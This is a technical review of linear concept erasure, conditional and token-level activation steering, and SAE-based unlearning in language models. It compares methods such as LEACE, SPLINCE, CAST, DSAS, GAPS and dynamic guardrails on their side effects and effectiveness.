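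*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a control, random erasure matched to LEACE in energy. At layer 11 of BERT, erasing negation reduced the distance between closely matched pairs of sentences by about 10%, while random erasure had almost no effect. Across three concepts, erasure passed 8 of 11 checks that it affected only the intended concept. One check started from 96.3% accuracy, which left no room to detect a drop.

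LEACE also does less damage than removing the direction in which activations vary most. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) erased information about documents' source or language from their embeddings. Removing the main direction of variation improved the target tasks less consistently than LEACE and severely degraded performance on MTEB, a general benchmark for embeddings. LEACE helped most when the concept lay along a dominant direction.

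### Scrubbing a concept from every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't stop later layers from computing it again, so concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so concept scrubbing has to fit the edits from the first layer to the last, using activations that already include the earlier edits.

*LEACE* scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models. The table shows bits per byte of text for four of them, where lower is better. The SAL eraser removes the same directions by orthogonal projection, without whitening. The random edits removed the same number of dimensions.

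| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models. Both methods meet the same condition for erasure, so the extra damage must come from how SAL meets it. For LLaMA 7B, this avoidable damage is about 1.5 bits, more than the entire loss under LEACE.

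The rest of the loss is harder to interpret. *LEACE* takes it as strong evidence that the models rely on parts of speech. But the scrubbed Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that lacked only grammatical information could still use those frequencies, so at least some of the loss probably comes from layers receiving activations that they can't process normally.

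The random control doesn't rule this out, because it matches LEACE in the number of dimensions but not in the size of the change. Random directions may carry far less of the activations' variance.

### From erasing to swapping

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that directional ablation is a special case of LEACE. If the activations have mean zero (μ = 0) and are already white, W is the identity matrix. LEACE then removes the component along Σ_xz, which points in the direction of the difference between the class means. Real activations are rarely white, so directional ablation usually moves them further than necessary.

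Gaintseva and colleagues extend LEACE from erasing a concept to swapping it with its opposite. They require the covariance with the label to become the negative of the original rather than zero. The smallest edit that achieves this, LEACE-Switch, subtracts twice as much as LEACE. In the worked example, it swaps (2, 1) with (0, 1), and (0, −1) with (−2, −1). Reflecting only the first coordinate would send (2, 1) to (−2, 1), which no input produces.

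A full swap is often more than a designer wants, because it also turns the target concept into the source. MidSteer works in one direction. Let g₁ and g₂ be the covariances of the activations with the source and target labels. For one pair of concepts, its edit is

x′ = x + [g₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / g₁ᵀΣ⁻¹g₁] (g₂ − g₁)

The fraction measures how much of the source is present, and the edit replaces that amount of the source with the target. If g₂ is zero, the edit is LEACE.

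In the image generator SDXL, ordinary reflection, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. When the prompt asked for a motorcycle, the first two reduced the motorcycle score from 70.7 to about 53, while MidSteer left it at 70.7.

Gaintseva and colleagues tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. The unrelated concepts in the table are sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics. A language model graded each from 0 to 10. The last column shows how similar the steered model's answers to MMLU questions were to the unsteered model's answers.

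| Method, at strength 5 | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts | Similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 | 0.90 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 | 0.95 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 | 0.94 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity the most and left the unrelated concepts intact, so weak steering does not explain its low side effects. Ordinary steering was worse on every measure. At strength 3 it did little harm to the unrelated concepts but also hardly reduced toxicity. The swap was only half successful, however, because MidSteer did not make the answers more helpful. The MMLU answers also changed somewhat, which the grades for unrelated concepts did not reflect.

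### Protecting a task that goes with the concept

LEACE keeps activations close to their original values without considering which information matters. This can be a problem when a designer wants to keep something that is correlated with the erased concept. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition:

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

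where y is the label of the task to protect. Their method chooses the smallest edit that meets both conditions. They call it SPLICE, but later papers, including *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), use the name SPLINCE.

Suppose that in the worked example a task label has covariance 1 with x₁ and 2 with x₂. LEACE would change these covariances to 2 and 2. SPLINCE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂), which preserves both covariances but increases the mean squared change from 1 under LEACE to 1.25. The two methods agree only if the task and concept directions are perpendicular after whitening, and being perpendicular in the original space isn't enough.

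Holstege and colleagues also prove that this choice often makes no difference. All edits that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if a new linear classifier is trained on the edited activations without regularization. In the example, (0, x₂), (x₂, x₂) and (x₂/2, x₂) all contain only x₂, and training can adjust the classifier's weights to compensate for the differences between them. The choice matters when later layers stay fixed, as they do in steering.

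The test used the last layer of Llama models and prompts about professions. The goal was to erase stereotypes, such as the assumption that a plumber is male, but keep facts, such as a waitress being female. The table shows how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of the model writing "he" rather than "she". A value of 1 means no influence.

| | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
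|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed most of the influence of stereotypes, so their side effects can be compared at a nearly equal main effect. SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE did in both models. In Llama 2 7B, however, it raised that influence well above its original level. This is also a side effect, and it shows that preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee that behavior stays the same.

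SPLINCE can also fail when applied to middle layers. Holstege and colleagues point out that it prioritizes preserving the task's covariance over keeping the edit small, so it may distort the activations severely.

### When the least-squares solution harms related concepts

A least-squares solution can be optimal and still do serious harm to one particular concept. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove this for Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which erases objects and styles from image generators by changing a weight matrix W₀. UCE minimizes

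|Wc − W₀c\*|² + Σⱼ |Wpⱼ − W₀pⱼ|²

where c is the embedding of the concept to erase, c\* that of a neutral substitute, and each pⱼ that of a concept to preserve. The solution balances all these errors against one another, so it needn't make any of them zero. If the overlap between a preserved concept and the target, after a rescaling similar to whitening, is λ times the target's overlap with itself, the preserved concept's output changes at least λ times as much as the target's. With λ = 0.3, for example, it changes at least 30% as much.

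This theorem doesn't apply directly to LEACE, which treats erasure as a strict condition. But LEACE also minimizes an average and doesn't protect any particular concept.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative uses two projections. One finds a substitute for the target among combinations of safe concepts. The other restricts the weight change to directions perpendicular to all preserved embeddings, so the matrix maps those embeddings to exactly the same outputs as before. A target close to the span of the preserved concepts needs a larger edit, as with a steering vector that spares chosen features.

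Researchers erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and measured how well a classifier recognized the other nine in the model's images. UCE reduced that accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on average, and double projections reduced it by 2.4. Double projections also erased the targets more thoroughly, leaving them recognizable in 0.8% of images, compared with 7.8% for UCE. The largest difference came from erasing cassette players, which reduced accuracy on the other objects by 20.8 points with UCE and 3.3 with double projections.

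The remaining loss of 2.4 points occurs because the edited matrix receives slightly different vectors from the ones the method protects. The model adds information about word positions to the embeddings, and its attention layers mix the embeddings of different words. On FLUX, a newer model, Zhang and colleagues edited the embedding layers directly, and the average loss was 0.6 points.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

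A nonlinear predictor can still detect a concept easily after LEACE. For example, if one class has the values −2 and 2 and the other has −1 and 1, their means are equal, but the distance from zero identifies the class perfectly.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (*MANCE*, 2026) measured how much of this information survives in practice. They erased gender, safety and sycophancy from the middle layers of 13 language models, then trained a small neural network to detect each concept. After erasure with LEACE, the network still beat guessing the most common label by about 19 percentage points on average. For sycophancy, however, linear methods were enough to erase the concept.

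LEACE reduced accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when the target was gender, by no more than one point in 38 of the 39 cases. The loss was this small partly because LEACE left much of the target concept in place.

More thorough erasure can have larger side effects. In a test in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), LEACE removed one of 300 dimensions and reduced concept detection from 88.0% to only 84.5%, with almost no loss on the main task. Two nonlinear methods reduced detection to about 54%, close to chance, but they also lowered accuracy on the main task by about two points and reduced the number of dimensions the activations spanned by 36 and 132, respectively.

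MANCE reduces this side effect by keeping the edited activations similar to natural ones. It repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation in the direction that weakens the probe's prediction. Before each move, it finds the nearest natural activations and keeps only the part of the move that lies along the directions in which they vary. It also limits the length of the move. The strongest version, which starts with LEACE and another closed-form edit, reduced detection of the erased concept to chance on average, while lowering the control concept's score by at most three points in 37 of the 39 cases.

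A version without these restrictions left the concept detectable by about 10 points at the same limit, and stayed within the limit in only 30 cases. This suggests that leaving the normal range causes some of the damage from erasure, separately from overlap. But the comparison changes both the direction and how the method sets the length of each step, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Avitan and colleagues also measured only what probes could detect, not what the edited models would write.

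### A small distance can be a large change in behavior

The mean squared distance that LEACE minimizes is a reasonable proxy for the change in a model's behavior when edits are small and later computation weighs directions the same way on every input. Either condition may fail in a language model. Because the distance is an average, it can also hide large changes to individual activations.

Oblique projections can make activations longer. In the worked example, LEACE turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), while orthogonal projection leaves it unchanged. In early scrubbing experiments, this growth compounded over the layers of some models until the numbers overflowed. SAL never caused an overflow, although it did more damage on average. When the LEACE projection would increase the total variance, *LEACE* mixes in just enough of the orthogonal projection to prevent the increase. Any mixture of the two still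 erases the concept, because both projections send Σ_xz to zero.

Comparing texts directly can reveal changes that these distances miss. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reconstructs the random choices behind a text and reuses them after an intervention, so the two versions differ only because of the edit. In these comparisons, common interventions had considerable unwanted effects on the text.

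LEACE has not helped with refusal so far. Marshall and colleagues briefly tried it in place of the simpler projection in affine concept editing, hoping to make refusal depend less on the prompt. LEACE brought no improvement and was "actively detrimental in many cases". They give no numbers or explanation.

One possible cause is error in the estimated covariance matrix. LEACE divides by the variance in each direction, so small errors matter most where activations hardly vary. The same problem may have made the pseudoinverse fail in SAE-targeted steering. A good estimate takes a lot of data. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples for the covariance matrix and 1,000 for the concepts. Another possibility is that the direction that best predicts whether a model will refuse is a poor guide to how far an edit must move the activation to change that decision.

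## Does it help to steer only on the inputs that call for it?

Even an edit with the right direction and level can do harm on inputs that didn't need it. A push toward refusal is useful when someone makes a dangerous request, but not when they ask for a recipe. A gate is a rule for when to apply an edit. O'Brien and colleagues used a simple gate, clamping a refusal feature only on prompts that a separate classifier flagged as unsafe. Later methods base the gate on the model's own activations.

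### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced conditional activation steering (CAST). It uses a condition vector c to recognize a type of prompt and a behavior vector v to change the answer:

1. Run the prompt through the model and read the activation h at a chosen layer.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c.
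3. If the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold θ, add αv at the steered layers for every token the model generates. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

As a formula, the edit is

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) αv

where f is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The projection points either along c or in the opposite direction, so the similarity equals |h·c|/(|h||c|) and ignores the sign of h·c. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function.) Harmful prompts don't always score higher than harmless ones, so a search over training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that counts. In the chat model Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opens when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048.

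Lee and colleagues built the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and the same number of ordinary instructions. They then tested seven chat models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
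|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
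| Average | 43.8 | 93.0 | 84.0 | 1.8 | 85.4 | 3.6 |

Without the gate, the behavior vector makes the models refuse almost everything. Adding the gate lowers the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 9 points and brings the rate on harmless prompts nearly back to normal.

We can also use these rates to estimate roughly how often the gate opened, if we assume that the prompts it missed were as hard to refuse as the rest. By this estimate, it opened on about 76% to 83% of the harmful prompts and 1% to 7% of the harmless ones for six of the models. The estimate fails for Qwen 1.5 32B, which refused slightly more harmful prompts with the gate than without it.

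When the gate stays closed, the model answers as it would without steering, including any mistakes. Lee and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen model for two countries that use the euro. It refused under constant steering and answered under CAST, but it wrongly named the European Union as the first country.

### A graded gate

CAST makes one decision for the whole answer. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gate that can open partway and reads every token. At each steered layer, a small classifier estimates the probability g(h) that an activation comes from undesired text. If T(h) is the activation after some steering edit, dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) uses

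h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

For CAA, this simplifies to h′ = h + g(h)αv. The classifier is trained on as few as 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, using the average activation of each sentence because nobody has labeled which words make a sentence toxic.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested how far each method could reduce toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. The table shows the percentage of continuations that were toxic when the prompts were designed to provoke toxicity. MERA, like AlphaSteer, is a conditional method.

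| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

DSAS improved on plain CAA in all three models, with similar side effects. Its perplexity was slightly lower than CAA's, and its MMLU accuracy was within 0.2 points. But a gate doesn't guarantee a better trade-off. On Gemma 2, CAST, which is also gated, removed far less toxicity than ungated CAA.

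### Gating single dimensions

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two more gates, which act separately on each number, or dimension, in an activation. The first is fixed in advance and keeps a dimension only if its values on toxic and non-toxic examples differ reliably. With 700 examples of each kind, the toxic example must have the higher value in more than about 61% of toxic/non-toxic pairs, or in fewer than about 39%.

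The second gate checks the current value of each dimension at every step. It models the values on toxic and non-toxic text as two bell curves and steers the dimension only if the toxic curve fits the current value better. Suppose a dimension averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with equal spread. The gate then steers it only when its value is above 1. The full edit is

h′ = h + αg(h) (m₁ ⊙ m₂(h)) ⊙ v

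where m₁ and m₂ are lists of zeros and ones from the two gates, ⊙ multiplies dimension by dimension, and g is the gate from CAST or DSAS.

The results below are for Gemma-3 4B, under the same limits on lost ability as in the DSAS test. The last column is the average probability the model assigned to the correct MMLU answer.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU probability |
|---|---|---|---|
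| No steering | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 |
| DSAS with fixed gate | 2.06% | 16.34 | 0.571 |
| DSAS with current-value gate | 1.26% | 15.29 | 0.572 |
| DSAS with both (GAPS) | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 |

The drop to 0.48% is impressive, but it uses more of the budget than DSAS alone, so the version with only the current-value gate makes a fairer comparison. That version cuts toxicity by almost two-thirds relative to DSAS, with lower perplexity and nearly the same MMLU result. The gains were smaller for removing concepts such as "baby" or "church" from text. In Qwen-3 1.7B, adding GAPS to DSAS lowered the remaining mentions from 66% to 59% of their original level.

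Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, found that steering fewer dimensions can help because some dimensions of an attention head's output raise accuracy when steered, while others lower it or do nothing. On a set of yes-or-no questions, steering all 128 dimensions of one head raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.7%. Steering only the best of the 32 dimensions they tried raised it to 74.5%, though some of that small advantage over steering the whole head may be luck, since they picked the best of 32 results.

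Leaving out dimensions can't reduce interference below the geometric minimum. In the idealized layer, the best edit points along the target's readout direction, which normally uses many dimensions. If that direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gate blocks the first dimension, the second must change by 1.25 to raise the target by 1. The squared length of the edit rises from 1 to 1.56, and total interference rises with it. GAPS probably helps because its fixed gate can remove noise from a poorly estimated vector, and its current-value gate stops pushing dimensions that already look non-toxic, much as a floor doesn't change levels already above it.

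### From clamping to guardrails in unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Researchers often test it with multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology or cybersecurity, and check for side effects with unrelated questions. They commonly compare unlearning methods with RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

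In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) chose SAE features that were often active on hazardous biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia. They clamped each feature to a negative value wherever it was active and left it at zero elsewhere, so the method already contains a gate. In Gemma-2-2B, it could remove about as much knowledge as RMU but did more damage on unrelated questions.

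Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, suspected that the gate opened too easily, because many features have tiny nonzero values. One of their methods, Clamp Prime, raises the threshold slightly above zero. Another, Refusal Clamp, checks the hazardous features but then clamps a single feature related to refusal. Both removed more knowledge than RMU, at a higher cost:

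| Method | Hazardous biology accuracy | Unrelated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Khoriaty and colleagues combine forgetting and retention into one score. Refusal Clamp scores best, at 0.82 to RMU's 0.81, but the combined score does not show that it also had the largest side effects.

A single active token can open these gates. The dynamic guardrails of Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, look at the whole input instead. They compute the share of tokens on which at least one of the chosen features is active:

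ρ(x) = (tokens with a chosen feature active) / (all tokens)

The guardrail clamps the features only if ρ(x) exceeds a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of ρ on ordinary text. The next table uses only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the options, so that model's accuracy is 100%. For each method, Muhamed and colleagues chose the setting that removed the most knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the unrelated answers correct.

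| Method | Hazardous biology accuracy | Unrelated accuracy | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| Farrell and colleagues' clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

The guardrails remove far more knowledge for the same level of side effects. To find out why, Muhamed and colleagues also clamped their chosen features without checking ρ(x) first. Choosing better features helped by itself, reducing accuracy on the hazardous questions by a further 8% on average at the same clamping strength. But when clamping was strong, accuracy on unrelated questions fell without the ρ(x) check and stayed above 99% with it.

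### Average damage and damage where the gate opens

None of these results requires a cleaner edit. If a gate opens on a share ε of ordinary inputs and the edit does an average damage D there, the average side effect over all ordinary inputs is

ε × D

Suppose an edit lowers accuracy by 20 points wherever it acts. A gate that opens on 2% of ordinary inputs reduces the average loss to 0.4 points. If the designer then doubles the edit's strength and the loss where it acts rises to 60 points, the average loss becomes 1.2 points. That is still 94% less than the original edit's loss without a gate, although the edit now does three times as much harm where it acts.

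In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) present an extreme version of this approach. Their method, ARIA, uses SAE features to detect when a model is about to reveal unwanted knowledge, and then replaces the entire answer with "I don't know". They prove that the average loss of ability on ordinary inputs is at most the detector's false-alarm rate times the largest possible loss, even if the intervention is imprecise. In their tests, ARIA suppressed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and kept MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

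When a prompt triggers CAST, the side effects are the same as with ordinary steering, because the model receives the same vector at the same strength. Dynamic guardrails may do more damage than Farrell and colleagues' clamping on the prompts that trigger them, because the guardrails clamp the chosen features on every token, including tokens where those features were inactive.

Little work has examined side effects on the inputs that trigger steering. Lee and colleagues counted refusals but did not test whether steering changed anything else about the triggered answers. The DSAS and GAPS studies measured lost ability on Wikipedia text and MMLU questions, where a good toxicity gate applies almost no steering.

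The most direct evidence is a few examples. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas and had it continue a story about a monkey that eats them. With CAA and DSAS, the model avoided the word, but it wrote that the monkey "lives in the file" and drifted into computer jargon. Steered the same way, it continued a story about an old man in a forest normally. They also used DSAS in an image generator to blur pictures that contained bananas, and it usually blurred more than the bananas. Khoriaty and colleagues report that, in a small test, Refusal Clamp made their model respond to a hazardous question with gibberish.

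In a more systematic control experiment, Farrell and colleagues kept the original features as the trigger but clamped a randomly chosen feature instead. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed much less knowledge and raised the prediction loss more, so the direction of the edit mattered. In the older Gemma-2B, random directions worked just as well, so the precision seems to have come entirely from the trigger, and the edit only had to disrupt the model.

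The next best test uses material close to the target. Muhamed and colleagues had a model forget one set of BBC articles and keep another set from the same source. Its score on questions about the first set fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while its score on the second fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. This is a much harder test than asking about unrelated school subjects. But the result doesn't show whether the second score fell so little because the gate rarely opened on that set or because it did little damage when it opened.

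Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, steer every input in the task and use a gate to choose the direction. Their models had to judge whether an argument was logically valid, even if its conclusion was implausible. The method, K-CAST, finds the most similar training arguments and steers in one direction if most were valid and in the other if most were invalid. This raised accuracy by up to 15 points in models that constant steering had not helped. The improvement can't come from steering fewer inputs. But the gate itself predicts whether the argument is valid, so much of the gain may come from that prediction rather than from better reasoning by the steered model.

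### What gate errors cost

A gate that misses an input leaves the unwanted behavior in place, and one that opens by mistake applies the full edit to an input that didn't need it. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. With dynamic guardrails, thresholds above the 95th percentile let more hazardous knowledge through, and thresholds below the 90th did more damage to general knowledge.

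Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem if the inputs that call for steering are rare. On Qwen 1.5 1.8B, CAST's gate opened on an estimated 83% of harmful prompts and 2.3% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 prompts were harmful, the gate would open on about 83 of them and about 2,300 harmless ones. More than 96% of the triggered prompts would then be false alarms, so most of the damage from steering would fall on harmless requests. GAPS has a similar weakness, because its current-value gate assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally common. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest lowering the assumed share of toxic text when most inputs are harmless.

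Gates make more mistakes when the inputs are hard to tell apart. Lee and colleagues tried to restrict a model to one topic by making it refuse everything else. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which resemble other topics more closely. A gate can also learn the wrong distinction. Li and colleagues traced some of ARIA's false alarms to features for the writing style of the unlearning data rather than to the knowledge itself. In DSAS, a classifier that can't separate the two kinds of text gives values near 0.5 everywhere, so all text is steered at about half strength.

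### When gating exploits sparsity

Applying an edit less often would help even in a layer with a separate dimension for every feature. The gate exploits the sparsity of superposed features only if it also reduces the edit's side effects on the inputs where it acts. There are two ways to do this.

One reason to steer selectively is to remove only what the target feature contributes. Subtracting more than that disturbs other features, as in the example of three directions in a triangle. A gate that adjusts the subtraction to the feature's own activity can avoid this error.

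Clamping to a large negative value gives up this advantage. If a feature's level is 10, setting it to zero changes it by 10, while clamping it to −300, as Clamp Prime did, changes it by 310. In the idealized layer, the larger change causes 961 times as much squared interference. But Farrell and colleagues found that setting features to zero didn't remove knowledge. The clamps that did remove it rely on the gate to keep a very strong edit away from most inputs.

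The other way is to act when the features that overlap with the target are inactive. Suppose a feature for hazardous biology overlaps with one for cooking and one for ordinary medicine. Text that opens the gate is rarely about cooking, so thresholds can hide the interference with that feature. But such text is often about medicine, and the gate doesn't prevent interference there. The results of Muhamed and colleagues may reflect this pattern. With dynamic guardrails, accuracy stayed at 100% in history, geography and computer science but fell to 97.6% in human aging, the unrelated subject closest to biology, though that drop is probably only two questions.

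Better SAE features could make both approaches more precise. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) had models forget invented authors by scaling down the features most specific to each one. They never made a feature negative, so the edit removed only contributions that were present. The table shows the ratio of the rise in prediction loss on the target author to the rise on the authors to keep.

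| Model | 4,000 SAE features | 64,000 SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.1 | 6.1 |

In the two largest models, a bigger dictionary made forgetting much more selective, even though the models' number of dimensions stayed the same. In GPT-2 Large, the target author and the other authors also shared fewer of the relevant features. This supports the idea that a finer dictionary lets an edit make better use of sparsity.

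Two things weaken that conclusion. The table gives ratios, so a high value could come from an edit that removed hardly any knowledge. The edited models also appear to run on the SAE's reconstruction without the error term, which hurts performance on all authors and pulls the ratio toward 1. A larger dictionary usually reconstructs activations better, so part of the improvement may come from lower reconstruction error rather than from cleaner separation of the features.

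## Does it help to steer only at some tokens?

CAST steers either every token of an answer or none, depending on the prompt. Even in an answer that needs steering, many words would be the same without it. A designer can steer every token, the whole prompt, only the last prompt token, only the generated tokens, or only tokens that meet some rule.

The position of an edit matters because the model uses each activation to predict the next token and can also use it, through attention, to predict later ones. An edit to the prompt can therefore affect the whole answer, while an edit near the end of the answer affects only the few words that follow.

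### How much steering each position tolerates

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four positions using difference-in-means vectors for concepts such as C++ syntax. A language model judged whether each answer was normal, expressed the concept, or had collapsed into nonsense or heavy repetition. The table shows the multiple of the vector at which most answers began to collapse.

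| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |

The model tolerates steering 10 to 16 times as strong when it is applied only to the last prompt token rather than to the whole prompt. The total amount of steering can't be the only reason, because the model tolerates equally strong steering whether it is applied to all generated tokens, which changes up to 32 activations, or to just one. Steering the whole prompt may do more damage because the model attends to the prompt for every token it generates. Gao and colleagues also stopped each answer after 32 tokens, which left little time for damage to build up, so the model may tolerate less steering of generated tokens in longer texts.

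A high tolerance may only mean that steering at that position has less effect per unit of strength. To rule this out, we would also need to know how strongly we must steer at each position to produce the concept.

### Changing the tense of one verb

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, show how much timing can matter. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat the sentence "It is snowing." while they steered it toward the past tense. Changing only the position gave these results:

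| Tokens steered | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Only the last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Only the final token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| The latest token at every step of writing | It was a day… |
| Only the generated token before the verb | It was snowing. |
| Only the first generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |

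The model chooses between "is" and "was" from the activation at "It", so steering only at that token changes the tense and nothing else. Steering one token later is too late to change the verb, because the model has already written "is". Steering at every token also changes the tense, but it continues to affect the output after that, and the sentence no longer mentions snow.

This part of the study covers only two tenses and three sentences per task, so its results are only illustrative. Prompt edits worked only when the model had to repeat a sentence. When it had to convert a sentence to a different tense, only steering during generation worked.

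Steering at every step also changed the topic when the model was free to write anything. Without steering, Llama described a sunset over the ocean, but when steered toward the present tense, it wrote about a 25-year-old woman who had been a vegetarian for 10 years. Klerings and colleagues found that the directions for tense and aspect (for example, "was snowing" versus "had snowed") were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. That makes interference between those two features less likely, but it doesn't prevent tense steering from affecting a third property, such as the topic.

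### Steering on a coin flip

In most tasks, nobody knows in advance which token decides the outcome. *A Coin Flip Per Token* therefore tests what happens when the choice is random. At each token, the edit is

h′ = h + mαv

where m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The strength α stays at the value that worked best when steering every token.

At p = 0.5, Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Fear and sadness needed more steering, and the model kept more than 75% of the full effect only at about p = 0.7. Gemma-2-2B showed the same contrast. The last two columns give the average change in the probability that a classifier assigns to toxicity or fear.

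| Share of tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering 11% of the tokens achieves nearly half of the toxicity reduction seen at 87%, but only 5% of the increase in fear.

A second experiment suggests why. It steers each text with probability p, and only during the first 32 or 64 tokens. Dividing the average effect by the share of texts steered gives the approximate effect on a steered text. For toxicity, this is 0.20 to 0.26 with either window, close to the effect of steering 87% of all tokens. For fear, it is about 0.09 with the short window and 0.15 with the long one, averaged over the values of p. The opening words seem to determine whether a text becomes toxic, while fear requires continued steering.

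Perplexity and repetition rise with the share of tokens steered, so skipping tokens at random reduces this damage, but it also weakens the steering effect. Skipping is worthwhile for toxicity, because steering all the tokens instead of half adds damage and almost no benefit, but it is much less worthwhile for fear.

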